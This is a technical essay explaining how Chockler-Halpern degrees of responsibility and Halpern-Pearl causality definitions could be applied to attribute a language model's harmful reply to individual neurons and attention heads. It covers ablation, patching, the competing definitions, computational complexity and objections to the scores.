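# Chockler-Halpern Responsibility Scores and the Attribution of Harmful AI Outputs to Internal Components

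## How a neural network can be treated as a causal model

The Chockler-Halpern degree of responsibility is a number from 0 to 1 that grades how far one event caused another on a particular occasion. Chockler and Halpern introduced it in *Responsibility and Blame*, building on a definition of causation that Halpern had developed with Judea Pearl. Roughly, an event scores lower the more other things would have had to change before the outcome depended on it. Their examples involve voters, marksmen and people throwing rocks at a bottle, but a newer proposal would apply the same kind of analysis inside neural networks. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) disabled single layers of a language model and found that later layers compensated. This raised the question of which layer was responsible for the output, and they suggested that Halpern's work on actual causality, the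 study of what caused a particular event, might help answer it.

Suppose a chatbot is asked for help breaking into someone's email account and replies with usable instructions. An investigator has the model's weights, the prompt and a log of the run, and wants to know which internal parts caused the reply and how much each contributed. The Chockler-Halpern measure applies only if the network is a causal model in their sense.

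### Variables, equations and contexts

A structural causal model consists of exogenous variables, whose values come from outside the model, and endogenous variables, each with an equation that determines its value from the values of other variables. A context is one complete setting of the exogenous variables. (This is different from a language model's context, which is the text available to it.) Chockler and Halpern work with models that have no loops, so the equations have exactly one solution in each context. In their equation X = Y + U, if Y is 3 and U is 2, then X is 5. The equation also covers counterfactuals, so if Y had been 4 in the same context, X would have been 6.

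An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value. The investigator replaces the variable's equation with a constant and solves the remaining equations as before. The variable's usual causes no longer affect it, but its new value still affects the variables downstream. The standard notation for setting Y to 4 is do(Y = 4).

Feedforward networks, in which signals travel only from input to output, fit this definition almost directly. *Neural Network Attributions* (2019) contains a short early proof. Each neuron is a function of the neurons in the previous layer, so the neurons are the variables and those functions are the equations. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, writes a small network as H₁ = f₁(X), H₂ = f₂(H₁), Y = f₃(H₂). The network has no internal randomness, so the input and the intervention together determine every activation, meaning the number or vector that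 a component outputs on a given run. In an example from *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), a tiny network receives the input [0, 1]. Its two hidden units take the values −0.34 and 0.94, and its output is −1.2, which counts as "false". Setting the first unit to 1.34 changes the output to 0.48, which counts as "true".

An investigator can learn little from the causal graph alone. *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) uses the same mapping and observes that interventions on a neuron reveal a causal link to every neuron downstream, which merely reproduces the architecture. Almost everything in a network connects to the harmful reply, so separating the parts that mattered from those that were merely upstream requires the equations and the context.

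McGrath and colleagues point out that the usual difficulties of causal analysis are almost reversed in a neural network. An epidemiologist has to guess at the causal model and can rarely intervene, whereas someone studying a network knows every parameter, can read all the variables at once and can quickly run long chains of interventions. However, the network's variables have no obvious meaning, which may be one reason to look for causes among variables with clearer meanings. *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (2026) computes actual causes of a network's prediction, but its variables describe the input and are related by true-or-false equations.

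### From one forward pass to a whole reply

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector for each token position, the residual stream. Every layer adds to this vector twice. Attention heads bring in information from earlier positions, and then an MLP block, a small two-layer network, transforms each position on its own. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write layer ℓ as

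$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

leaving out a rescaling step. The neurons sit inside the MLP block. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, describe a neuron as a pair of weight vectors: one determines which patterns in the residual stream drive it, and the other is what it adds to the stream, scaled by its activation. After the last layer a matrix converts the stream into logits, one score per token in the vocabulary, and a further function turns the logits into probabilities. Because the layers only ever add, the final vector is a sum of contributions from individual components, which makes it tempting to score them one by one.

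For a single forward pass, the prompt is the context, the activations and logits are endogenous variables, and the layers supply the equations. Later positions never influence earlier ones, so there are no loops. Each neuron counts as a separate variable at each token position, so the number of variables is large. GPT-2 small, the baseline architecture in *Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026), has twelve layers, each with twelve heads and 3,072 MLP neurons. That makes about 37,000 variables per position, or 7.4 million over a text of 200 tokens.

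A language model generates a reply over many forward passes. Each pass gives probabilities for the next token, a sampler draws a token at random from them, and the model runs again on the lengthened text. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024) turns this loop into a structural causal model whose exogenous variables, the prompt and the sampler's noise, together determine the whole reply. The sampler picks the token t with the largest value of log D(t) + U(t), where D(t) is the model's probability for t and U(t) is a random number drawn from a Gumbel distribution.

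Reusing the random seed may not be enough to hold the noise fixed, because a text with a different number of tokens puts the random draws out of step. Chatzi and colleagues therefore store the state of the random-number generator at every step and replay each one. The choice of sampling mechanism also matters, because several mechanisms can produce identical token probabilities but differ in which token they would have produced had the probabilities been different. The Gumbel mechanism tends to keep the original token. For example, if it drew "A" at odds of 0.6 to 0.4, it still draws "A" after a change that raises the odds to 0.7 to 0.3. An investigator who knows the deployed sampler and its logged state can rerun it, but one who has only the text must infer the noise from it. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) provides an algorithm for that. Its experiments also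 showed that common ways of intervening inside a model have considerable unwanted side effects.

Halpern and Pearl's definition applies to statements that are true or false, so the model also needs a final variable for the harm event, which records whether a human or automatic judge finds the reply harmful. This extends the models of McGrath and colleagues, which stop at the logits, and of Chatzi and colleagues, which stop at the text. The variable is hard to use, though easy to define. Barez and colleagues report that most methods for tracing a behaviour through a network explain the choice of one token, and that behaviour spread over many tokens remains difficult. An investigator might instead study one decisive token, such as the one where the reply starts to comply, but that would answer a narrower question.

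### Ablation, patching and the indirect effect

To intervene on a component, an investigator replaces its activation with another value, and the choice of value matters. Researchers ablate a component to remove its contribution. Zero ablation replaces the activation with zeros, although *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), which uses this method for its main experiments, acknowledges that zero is not inherently a neutral state for the model. Mean ablation uses the component's average activation over a reference set of prompts, and resample ablation uses its activation on another prompt.

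*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) splits a head's output into an average and a deviation specific to the prompt. Zero ablation removes both, while mean ablation removes only the deviation. A head that contributes the same output on every prompt could therefore seem essential under zero ablation but seem to do nothing under mean ablation. Resampling substitutes the head's output from another prompt, so the result can depend on which prompt is used. McGrath and colleagues found substantial variation across the 15 alternative prompts they used.

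Patching copies an activation from one run into another. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate it with two prompts, "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The researcher runs the Louvre prompt and saves the activations, then runs the Colosseum prompt while overwriting one MLP block's output with its saved value, and checks how far the logits have moved from "Rome" towards "Paris". Repeating this for every block shows which ones carry the identity of the landmark. The choice of prompts determines what the test can detect, so if the Louvre prompt were replaced with the Colosseum sentence in Italian, the same procedure would locate parts that track the language.

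Patching can run in either direction between a clean run, which has the behaviour of interest, and a corrupted run, which does not. Noising copies corrupted activations into the clean run to test whether a component is necessary to keep the behaviour. Denoising copies clean activations into the corrupted run to test whether a component is sufficient to restore it. Heimersheim and Nanda use a toy circuit to show that the two tests can give very different results. If an output needs both A and B, noising either one breaks it, but denoising either one alone restores nothing. If the output needs only one of the two, noising A does nothing, because B still carries the signal, and denoising A restores everything. The same difference appears in real predictions. In Oskin's baseline model, one prediction fails without thirteen particular components, yet eight components are enough to produce it when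 everything else at that position is set to zero.

The usual way to put a number on all this is the indirect effect. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, define it for a component V and a score m, such as the logit of a particular token, as

$$\mathrm{IE} = m(x) - m\big(x \mid do(V = v')\big),$$

the score on the prompt x minus the score on the same prompt after V takes the replacement value v′. The name comes from thinking of the component as a relay between input and output. McGrath and colleagues start from the component instead and call the same kind of comparison its total effect, which invites confusion. They use "direct effect" for what changes when every other component stays frozen at its original value.

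Researchers often rescale patching results. Asiaee divides the improvement from a patch by the full gap between the corrupted and clean runs and clips the result to between 0 and 1. If the score is 4 on the clean run, −2 on the corrupted run and 1 after the patch, the component recovers 3 of the 6 points, or 0.5. This number measures how far the output moves when one component changes and later ones respond, so it is not a degree of responsibility, though it looks like one. In the circuit where either A or B is enough, noising gives each an indirect effect of zero. Halpern and Pearl's definition can still count both as causes, which is much of its appeal for networks with redundant parts.

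### Neurons and concepts

A neural network usually has no single neuron for a concept such as "this request is harmful". Networks tend to use distributed representations, in which a pattern across many neurons carries the information. Mueller and colleagues describe the relation between neurons and concepts as many-to-many, meaning that one concept involves many neurons and one neuron takes part in many concepts. Barez and colleagues call a neuron polysemantic if two distinct concepts both strongly activate it and interventions on it affect behaviour tied to each.

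The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network can represent more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction in activation space, nearly perpendicular to the others. Zhang and colleagues note that one neuron may then respond to several unrelated concepts. A feature is a direction or learned unit that stands for one concept, and features are candidates for scoring alongside neurons and heads.

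For the email break-in, this means that zeroing a single neuron may slightly weaken the model's recognition of harm and also disturb several unrelated things. The intervention is well defined as arithmetic, but how to interpret it in terms of concepts is much less clear.

### One reply or a kind of reply

Finding what caused a particular reply requires different evidence from finding what usually causes replies like it. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, illustrate the difference with refusal. In one experiment, researchers force an activation to a new value across a set of prompts and record how the refusal rate changes. In the other, they take a single prompt that got around the model's refusals and look for the change in activation that would have made the model refuse it. A positive result in the first experiment establishes an effect under the tested conditions, but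 it doesn't show that the component is *the* refusal mechanism or that the result carries over to new attacks. A positive result in the second holds for that one forward pass.

The Chockler-Halpern score applies to a single case, because it is defined for one context. Much of the available evidence concerns behaviour across many inputs. Mueller and colleagues observe that recent work leans towards explaining behaviour across examples, and Asiaee's statistical guarantees apply to an average over stated sets of inputs and interventions. An average can mislead about one run, since a head that mediates most refusals may have played no part on the prompt under investigation, perhaps because the request was in a language the head barely responds to.

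Someone with the weights, the prompt and the sampler's noise can test what would have happened if a raw activation had been different by changing it and rerunning the model. Joshi and colleagues therefore seem too pessimistic about raw activations when they warn that claims about what would have happened on the same prompt remain largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. Their warning is stronger when the supposed cause is a concept, such as the recognition of harm, because somebody must first establish which change in the activations changes that concept and nothing else.

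Responsibility in this technical sense is also much narrower than moral or legal responsibility. Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out an agent's intentions and alternatives. In one of their examples, a doctor treats a patient with a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure, and the patient dies. The doctor may bear degree of responsibility 1 for the death and still not be to blame. A court might care more about what the doctor should have known. An attention head has no knowledge and no duty to have known better, so even a score of 1 for a head does not determine whether the developer, the deployer or the user was at fault.

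## How causes and degrees of responsibility are defined

Under the "but for" test that courts use, an event caused an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it. Suppose Mr. B beats Mr. G by six votes to five. Each vote for Mr. B is a cause of his victory, because he would have lost if any one of his supporters had voted for Mr. G instead. If he wins 11–0, no voter acting alone could have changed the result, so under this test none of the votes caused his victory.

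Chockler and Halpern pair the election with a story from the philosophical literature. Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, both with perfect aim. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. If she hadn't thrown, Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle a moment later, so her throw fails the but-for test even though her rock broke the bottle. This is preemption, in which one cause acts and thereby stops a backup cause from acting. If the rocks had hit the bottle at the same time, this would have been overdetermination, in which several causes act at once and each would have been enough alone.

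Ablating one component at a time is a but-for test on a network, and it can fail in the same two ways as other but-for tests. If an investigator zeroes a head and the model still produces the break-in instructions, the investigator doesn't yet know whether the head was irrelevant or whether other components were able to produce the output without it.

### The original definition

Halpern and Pearl kept the idea of dependence but let the investigator test it under altered circumstances, called contingencies. If five of Mr. B's other supporters had voted for Mr. G, the count would have been 6–5, and one more switch would have changed the winner. Deciding which contingencies to accept is difficult because an investigator who could choose any contingency could make almost anything count as a cause.

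Chockler and Halpern use the original version of the definition. It applies to a causal model in one context and to an outcome φ, such as "the bottle shattered" or "the judge found the reply harmful". The event X = x is a cause of φ if it meets these conditions:

- AC1: X = x and φ both actually happened.
- AC2: The endogenous variables can be split into two groups, Z (which includes X) and W, and there are values x′ for X and w′ for W such that:
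  - (a) φ is false after do(X = x′, W = w′);
  - (b) φ is true after do(X = x, W = w′, Z′ = z\*), for every subset Z′ of the other variables in Z, where z\* stands for the values those variables actually had.
- AC3: The cause contains nothing superfluous, so no smaller part of it satisfies AC2.

AC1 rules out causes that never occurred. AC2(a) applies the but-for test under a contingency. With W set to the values w′, changing X must make the outcome disappear. AC2(b) checks the contingency. With W still altered but X back at its actual value, the outcome must return, and it must persist when the investigator resets any of the remaining variables to their actual values. Chockler and Halpern describe Z as the active causal process running from X to the outcome, and AC2(b) requires that process to work as it actually did. AC3 prevents "Suzy threw and sneezed" from counting as a cause, because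 the sneeze is unnecessary. Under this version of the definition, a cause is always a single event, which makes it easier to score components one at a time.

Under this definition, all eleven voters are causes of Mr. B's 11–0 win. For voter 1, W can contain five of the other voters, with their votes switched. Mr. B then loses 5–6 if voter 1 also switches, so AC2(a) holds, and wins 6–5 if voter 1 stays loyal, so AC2(b) holds. By symmetry, the same argument applies to the other ten voters.

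### Two models of the same bottle

For the rocks, the answer depends on which variables the model contains. A naive model has one variable for each throw, ST and BT, and one for the bottle shattering, BS. The bottle shatters if either child throws:

$$BS = ST \lor BT.$$

Suzy's throw is a cause because the bottle's shattering depends on it under the contingency that Billy doesn't throw. Billy's throw is also a cause, under the contingency that Suzy doesn't throw. This model doesn't represent whose rock reached the bottle first, so it can't distinguish preemption from overdetermination.

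A better model adds SH and BH, which record whether each child's rock actually hits the bottle:

$$SH = ST, \qquad BH = BT \land \lnot SH, \qquad BS = SH \lor BH.$$

Billy's rock hits only if he throws and Suzy's rock hasn't already hit. In the actual case, SH is 1 and BH is 0. Suzy's throw passes as before, under the contingency that Billy doesn't throw. The corresponding contingency for Billy's throw is that Suzy doesn't throw. AC2(a) holds because the bottle survives if neither child throws. AC2(b) then requires the bottle to shatter when Billy throws and Suzy doesn't, even if BH is reset to its actual value of 0. This condition fails because, with BH at 0 and no throw from Suzy, nothing hits the bottle.

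Moving BH into W doesn't make Billy's throw a cause. If the contingency sets BH to 1, the bottle shatters whether or not he throws, and if it sets BH to 0 while Suzy doesn't throw, the bottle survives either way. Suzy's throw is a cause and Billy's isn't, because the model now includes BH, whose actual value of 0 means that his rock never hit the bottle.

A network already contains many variables of this sort. If a backup head would have produced the harmful token but was inactive on the actual run, its recorded activation is the same kind of evidence as BH = 0. A coarse causal model that lists only "head A present" and "head B present" would omit this evidence.

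### Counting the changes

The degree of responsibility of X = x for φ is 0 if X = x is not a cause. Otherwise it is

$$\mathrm{dr} = \frac{1}{k+1},$$

where k is the smallest number of variables in W that must take values different from their actual ones for AC2 to hold. In the 11–0 vote k is 5, so each voter scores 1/6. In the 6–5 vote no other vote has to change, so k is 0 and each of the six winning voters scores 1, while the five on the losing side score 0. A 1001–0 landslide gives each voter 1/501.

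In Heimersheim and Nanda's toy circuits, A and B each score 1 if the output needs both of them, and 1/2 if either is enough. Chockler and Halpern also propose using the score to measure fault tolerance, and give an example from checking hardware and software designs. If a specification requires a condition to become true eventually, and it does so in three separate states of the system, each state scores 1/3 and the system can survive the failure of any two. Similarly, a low score for a component suggests that disabling it alone won't stop the harmful output.

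Suzy's score is less settled because it depends on the model. In the naive model it is 1/2, because Billy's throw has to change before hers becomes decisive. In the better model it is 1. The investigator can put BT and BH in W and leave both at their actual values, so that Billy throws and his rock doesn't hit. Whether the bottle shatters then depends only on Suzy's throw. Since k counts only the variables in W whose values change, it is 0.

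In this strange contingency, Suzy doesn't throw, and Billy throws with perfect aim but his rock misses. To handle such cases, Halpern and Pearl offer a refinement that lets AC2 use only allowable settings, which are the combinations of values the modeller considers reasonable. If the modeller rules out an accurate throw that misses, the investigator must use the contingency in which Billy doesn't throw, and Suzy's score returns to 1/2.

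The same choice arises in a network that repairs itself. Suppose one head produces the harmful token, and a later head is inactive but would produce the token if the first were disabled. The investigator can ablate the first head and freeze the second at its inactive value, an ordinary patching operation that gives the first head a score of 1. But the network would never reach that combination by itself, because disabling the first head activates the second. Ruling out the combination lowers the score to 1/2, assuming that silencing the second head is the only other change needed. Chockler and Halpern's formula allows either score, so a reported score means little unless the investigator also states which settings were allowable.

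*Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (Chockler, 2016) restates the definition in a way that changes the calculation again. It defines k as the size of the smallest W that establishes causation, which appears to count frozen variables as well as changed ones. On that reading, Suzy scores 1/2 in the better model even if every setting is allowable, because W must contain at least one variable, BT or BH. The difference is minor in a small example, but in a transformer an investigator might freeze hundreds of activations to isolate one path. The score could then be 1 under the definition in *Responsibility and Blame* and a few thousandths under the later one.

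The responsibility score also depends on the choice of variables. Chockler and Halpern redescribe the 11–0 election with one variable for voter 1 and a single ten-part variable for everybody else. Changing five of those ten votes now counts as one change, so voter 1's score rises from 1/6 to 1/2. They suggest fixing this by weighting the variables and defining the score as wt(X)/(wt(W) + wt(X)), where W is the set of least total weight that satisfies AC2. If voter 1 has weight 1, the ten-part variable needs a weight of 5 to restore the score of 1/6. A weight of 10, one for each vote it contains, gives 1/11. The modeller therefore has to know how many votes needed to change before choosing the right weight.

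Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, considers this sensitivity to the model an advantage. A causal claim is always relative to a model, so people who disagree about a cause can argue about which model better describes the world, as lawyers often do.

### Updated and modified versions

Halpern and Pearl revised their definition after Hopkins and Pearl found a counterexample. A prisoner dies if A loads B's gun and B shoots, or if C loads and shoots his own gun. In the example, A loads B's gun, B doesn't shoot, and C shoots. Aleksandrowicz, Chockler and colleagues (2014), in *The Computational Complexity of Structure-Based Causality*, explain that the original definition makes A's loading a cause of the death even though B never fired. It does so because, in the contingency where B shoots and C doesn't, the prisoner dies only if A loaded the gun. This contingency changes two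 variables, so A would have a responsibility score of 1/3.

The updated definition strengthens AC2(b) by requiring that the outcome also return when only some of the variables in W take their altered values. If C does not shoot but B behaves as he actually did, the prisoner lives, so A no longer counts as a cause. A network could contain many parts like A, such as a head that copies information which no later component reads on that run. Under the original definition, such a head could earn a positive score for the harmful reply, so an investigator who uses Chockler and Halpern's formula would do better to pair it with the updated condition. One drawback is that a cause may then consist of several events, as Halpern (2008) showed in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*.

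Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, went further and forbade altered contingencies altogether. The investigator may still give the candidate a new value but can only freeze other variables where they actually were. AC2 shrinks to a single requirement, that for some set W with actual values w\* and some x′,

$$\varphi \text{ is false after } do(X = x',\; W = w^*).$$

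AC2(b) is no longer needed, since with X and W both at their actual values the model reproduces what happened. In the rock-throwing example, freezing BH at 0 makes the bottle's shattering depend on Suzy's throw. Freezing variables at their actual values never makes it depend on Billy's throw, because Suzy's rock hits whatever he does. People argue the case in a similar way in ordinary life, by pointing out that Billy's rock never touched the bottle.

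The drawback of the modified definition is that a cause is often a set of events. Suppose lightning strikes a forest, an arsonist drops a match, and either alone would have been enough for the fire. If the match is held fixed at "dropped", the forest burns even without the lightning, and the reverse also holds, so neither event by itself is a cause. The pair is a cause, because changing both prevents the fire, and each event is "part of a cause". In the 11–0 election, any six of the voters together form a cause, since six switches are the fewest that defeat Mr. B. Halpern proved that anything that is part of a cause under the modified definition is a cause under both earlier versions, so the new definition is the strictest of the three. Under all three, any event that passes the plain but-for test is a cause.

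Halpern's 2015 paper recommends combining the modified definition with degrees of responsibility but gives no formula for doing so. One natural way is to score an event by 1 divided by the size of the smallest cause that includes it. This gives 1/6 for the 11–0 vote and 1/2 for the lightning, the same as before, but it leaves open whether frozen variables should be added to the denominator. Suzy's throw is a complete cause by itself once BH is frozen, so her score is 1 if the frozen variable is left out and 1/2 if it is added. Under the earlier definitions, an investigator could sometimes avoid this question by choosing a contingency that changed variables from their actual values. Every contingency under the modified definition consists of frozen variables, so the scoring rule must specify whether they count. In his 2016 book *Actual Causality*, Halpern put the measure under the heading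 "A Naive Definition of Responsibility".

Freezing variables can also turn part of a cause into a full cause. Halpern adds three variables to the forest fire example, recording whether the fire started from lightning only, from the match only, or from both. Freezing "match only" at its actual value of 0 makes the fire depend on the lightning, so the lightning becomes a cause by itself. He argues that this is reasonable because anyone who includes those variables presumably cares how the fire started. But a network contains its variables whether or not anyone cares about them. If a downstream neuron responds to one component's signal only when a redundant partner is missing, freezing that neuron could make the partner a full cause. Redundant components in a real transformer might therefore count as single causes more often than the original forest fire example suggests.

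The versions also give different results for elections with more than two candidates. If A beats B by 17 votes to 2, B's supporters are not causes of A's victory under any version. If a third candidate, C, is also running but receives no votes, the original and updated definitions make B's two supporters causes of A's win. Had eight of A's supporters switched to C, A would have led C by nine votes to eight. One of B's supporters could then have created a tie by also voting for C, so in that case their vote for B keeps A ahead. That supporter's vote has a responsibility score of 1/9 under Chockler and Halpern's measure, whereas B's supporters have no responsibility under the modified definition.

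Choosing the next token resembles such an election, with tens of thousands of candidates. The original and updated definitions could therefore give a component a small positive score for a harmful token even if the component was pushing towards a different token, because it might have pushed towards a third. This is a good reason to prefer the modified definition when the outcome is which token ranked first.

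In one of Halpern's examples, whether something counts as a cause can depend on the values a variable could have taken. Company A dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant into a river and company B dumps 60, when 80 is enough to kill the fish. Under the modified definition, only A is a cause, because B's 60 kilograms made no difference given what A did. Under the earlier versions, B is also a cause if A could have dumped, say, 50 kilograms, but not if A's only options were 0 and 100. An activation can usually take many intermediate values, so the earlier versions would tend to find more causes in a network than they would if each activation were treated as either on or off.

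The definitions are still disputed. *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021) finds only three disagreements between the updated and modified versions on Halpern's examples when "part of a cause" counts as a cause. It also describes a case where Halpern accepts that the modified version gives the wrong result, and proposes a rival definition that gives the right one.

One remaining problem closely resembles self-repair. A bodyguard puts an antidote in a victim's coffee. An assassin adds poison only because the antidote is there, and the victim survives. Every version of the definition counts the antidote as a cause of the survival, because with the poison held fixed, the victim would die without the antidote. But without the antidote there would have been no poison, and the victim would have survived anyway. Halpern addresses this by ranking possible states by how normal they are and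 discarding contingencies that are less normal than what happened. A world where the assassin poisons coffee that has no antidote contradicts the story, so Halpern's method discards it. An investigator could apply the same method to a network, but would need a ranking of internal states from normal to abnormal, which the equations alone don't provide.

### Degree of blame

Responsibility assumes that the investigator knows the context and the equations. Degree of blame allows for uncertainty about both. Let K be the set of situations that an agent considers possible before acting, where a situation is a model M together with a context u, and let Pr give the probability of each. The degree of blame for setting X to x is the expected degree of responsibility:

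$$\mathrm{db} = \sum_{(M,u)\in K} \mathrm{dr}\big((M_{X\leftarrow x},u),\, X=x,\, \varphi\big)\,\Pr(M,u),$$

where M with the subscript X ← x is the model after the agent has acted.

Chockler and Halpern illustrate the difference between responsibility and blame with a firing squad of ten excellent marksmen. One rifle holds live bullets, the others hold blanks, and nobody knows which rifle is live. All ten fire and the prisoner dies. The marksman with the live bullets has degree of responsibility 1 and the other nine have 0. Each has degree of blame 1/10, because each believed his shot had a one in ten chance of being fatal.

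Blame can also average different degrees of responsibility. Suppose Suzy thinks four situations equally likely before she throws: the bottle is already broken, Billy's rock will land at the same moment as hers, hers will land first, or Billy hasn't thrown. Her degrees of responsibility are 0, 1/2, 1 and 1, so her blame is their average, 5/8. If the modeller rules out the setting in which Billy's accurate throw misses, the third value falls to 1/2, which lowers her blame to 1/2.

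The degree of blame depends on whose beliefs go into the formula and when those beliefs are held. Chockler and Halpern consider a farmer, Joe, whose insecticide raises a neighbour's chance of catching a cold from 20% to 30%. Once the neighbour has a cold, there is a one-in-three chance that the spraying made the difference, so Joe's degree of blame is 1/3. Chockler and Halpern distinguish between what an agent believed beforehand, what the agent should have believed, and what the agent believes afterwards, and note that different legal theories have treated each as relevant.

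The same averaging may be useful to people who examine a neuron, although the neuron itself can't have a degree of blame in this sense. An investigator who has the text of a reply but not the sampler's logged noise could consider every noise setting consistent with the text, compute a component's responsibility in each, and report the expected value. Calculating a developer's blame for releasing the model would require a distribution over the prompts and behaviours that the developer expected, or should have expected, beforehand.

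### How hard the scores are to compute

The table shows how difficult it is, in the worst case, to decide whether something is a cause under each version of the definition. In a binary model, every variable has only two possible values.

| Version | Is this single event a cause? | Is this set of events a cause? |
|---|---|---|
| Original, binary models | NP-complete | Causes are always single events |
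| Original, general models | Σ₂ᴾ-complete | Causes are always single events |
| Updated | Σ₂ᴾ-complete, even in binary models | D₂ᴾ-complete |
| Modified | NP-complete | D₁ᴾ-complete |

An NP-complete problem is one where a proposed answer is quick to check but no known method finds an answer quickly in every case. Under the modified definition, one run of the model can test a proposed choice of variables to freeze, but finding the right variables may mean trying an enormous number of combinations. Σ₂ᴾ-complete problems are harder because even checking a proposed answer can take an exhaustive search. Here, that is because AC2(b) has to hold for every subset of the remaining variables. The D classes combine two questions, whether a set satisfies AC2 and whether any smaller set would do.

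Computing the degree of responsibility adds little to the difficulty of deciding whether something is a cause. Chockler and Halpern's method is a binary search that uses an oracle, a hypothetical device that determines in one step whether a score is at least a given value. It needs only about log₂ n queries for a model with n variables, or about 23 for the 7.4 million neuron activations in a 200-token run of GPT-2 small. But answering each query is NP-complete in binary models and Σ₂ᴾ-complete in general ones, so the difficulty lies in the queries rather than the search. Computing the degree of blame requires the same work for every situation the agent considers possible, although the situations can be processed in parallel.

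Neural networks count as general models because their activations take many values. Even when an investigator only switches components on or off, the components downstream respond with values in between.

These are worst-case results, and particular systems can be much easier. *Causality, Responsibility and Blame in Team Plans* (Alechina, Halpern and Logan, 2020) studies why plans carried out by several agents fail, and proves that responsibility and blame can be computed in polynomial time for many plans of interest. From her experience in hardware verification, Chockler judges that computing responsibility in full is intractable for all but very small systems, but reports that it becomes manageable if engineers look only for causes whose responsibility exceeds a chosen threshold. IBM's verification platform RuleBase marks the likely causes of a failure using a one-pass approximation, which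 she says matches the exact set of causes on all but contrived examples.

A threshold would also help with a network that has few parts. Suppose an investigator treats each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads as one variable, allows one replacement value for each, and looks only for scores of at least 1/3. Then at most two other heads can change, which leaves 10,297 contingencies for each candidate, before the extra checks that AC2(b) requires. A well-equipped laboratory could test all of these. If the variables were 7.4 million neuron activations instead, each candidate would have about 27 trillion pairs to test, which is too many for any laboratory.

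### Objections to the score

The scores need not add up to one. Six winning voters in a 6–5 election score 1 each, for a total of 6, and the eleven voters in the 11–0 election total 11/6. A score of 1/2 therefore doesn't mean "half the cause", and Chockler and Halpern concede that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name. They also point out that a lone voter in a 1–0 election gets the same score as a winning voter in a 100–99 election, though the second might fairly object that 99 other people voted the same way. Halpern was working on an alternative that would use the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a total among contributors. The objection rules out using the scores as shares of responsibility, but it matters much less if the investigator wants to know how many other components would have to be changed before disabling this one would stop the output.

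The score also does not reflect the size of a contribution. Chockler and Halpern describe a porch that can bear 999 pounds and collapses after one person dumps 900 pounds of garbage on it and another dumps 100. By their definition, each person has degree of responsibility 1, because removing either pile would have saved the porch. They instead give each a degree of 1/2, and say that the first person intuitively deserves more and that their weighted formula can accommodate this. But the weights leave both scores at 1, because nothing else has to change and W is empty.

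If the porch can bear only 50 pounds, either pile alone is enough to collapse it, and the weighted formula does give them different scores. With weights equal to the poundage, the scores are 0.9 and 0.1. In a network, weighting components by the size of their activations would therefore change the scores of redundant components but not those of jointly necessary ones.

In *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022) raise a different problem that arises when the same agent acts many times. They model teams of agents that make decisions in sequence with incomplete information. They hold that an agent's responsibility should depend partly on how many causes it takes part in, and that an agent shouldn't be able to lower its score by acting so that more of its own actions would need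 changing.

The researchers tested several definitions on simulated games of Goofspiel, a card game. Most games with 12 actions had at least 13 actual causes under the modified definition, and several of these causes broke rules that the researchers consider reasonable. Correcting for this changed the agents' degrees of responsibility by 50% to 112% in total, depending on the method. An attention head acts at every token position, so giving it a single score also requires combining many small causes. These results suggest that the method of combining them could matter a lot.

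American tort law often doesn't divide responsibility this way. If Suzy's and Billy's rocks hit a $100 bottle together, each thrower scores 1/2, but under a standard legal principle, one wrongdoer's responsibility doesn't shrink because there was another. Under joint and several liability, the owner can recover the full $100 from Suzy if Billy can't pay. And although Billy scores 0 when Suzy's rock hits first, Chockler and Halpern think that standard legal practice would probably hold him partly responsible. They answer that a formal analysis could still clarify the basis for such judgments. This modest defence gives no reason to read a score as someone's share of the damages.

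Degree of blame accounts for what an agent believed but not for what the agent wanted. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) includes both by defining intention and blameworthiness relative to a probability distribution over causal models and a utility function, which ranks outcomes by how much the agent values them. These definitions suit a person or a company, and perhaps a whole AI system if somebody can say what it values. They would be hard to apply to a single head or neuron, which has no utility function.

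Evidence from human judgement only partly supports the measure. Aleksandrowicz and colleagues cite experiments by Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan, among others, as showing that degree of responsibility captures how people allocate responsibility "at a qualitative level". This supports the general pattern that people hold someone less responsible as the outcome depends less closely on what that person did, but it is weaker support for the exact values, such as 1/6 for a voter in an 11–0 election.

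The reviewers of *Actual Causality* for the British Society for the Philosophy of Science remark that a formula that works smoothly for machines can clash with intuition in cases from law and everyday life, where moral feelings get mixed in. A transformer is much more like a machine than a legal case, so those clashes matter less here. But almost every argument for one version of the definition over another relies on people's intuitions about examples involving voters, bottles and poisoned coffee. Few people have firm intuitions about which of two redundant MLP neurons caused a token, so there is no comparable set of agreed cases for testing the scores inside a network.

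## The case for scoring the network's own units

Experiments may help where intuition fails, and networks are unusually easy to experiment on. Anyone with a language model's weights can change five activations and run it again, whereas nobody can rerun an election with five ballots changed. The weights specify every equation, and testing each counterfactual in Halpern and Pearl's definition takes one forward pass. An investigator who scores neurons and attention heads doesn't have to decide what the model's concepts are, because the architecture already divides the network into units.

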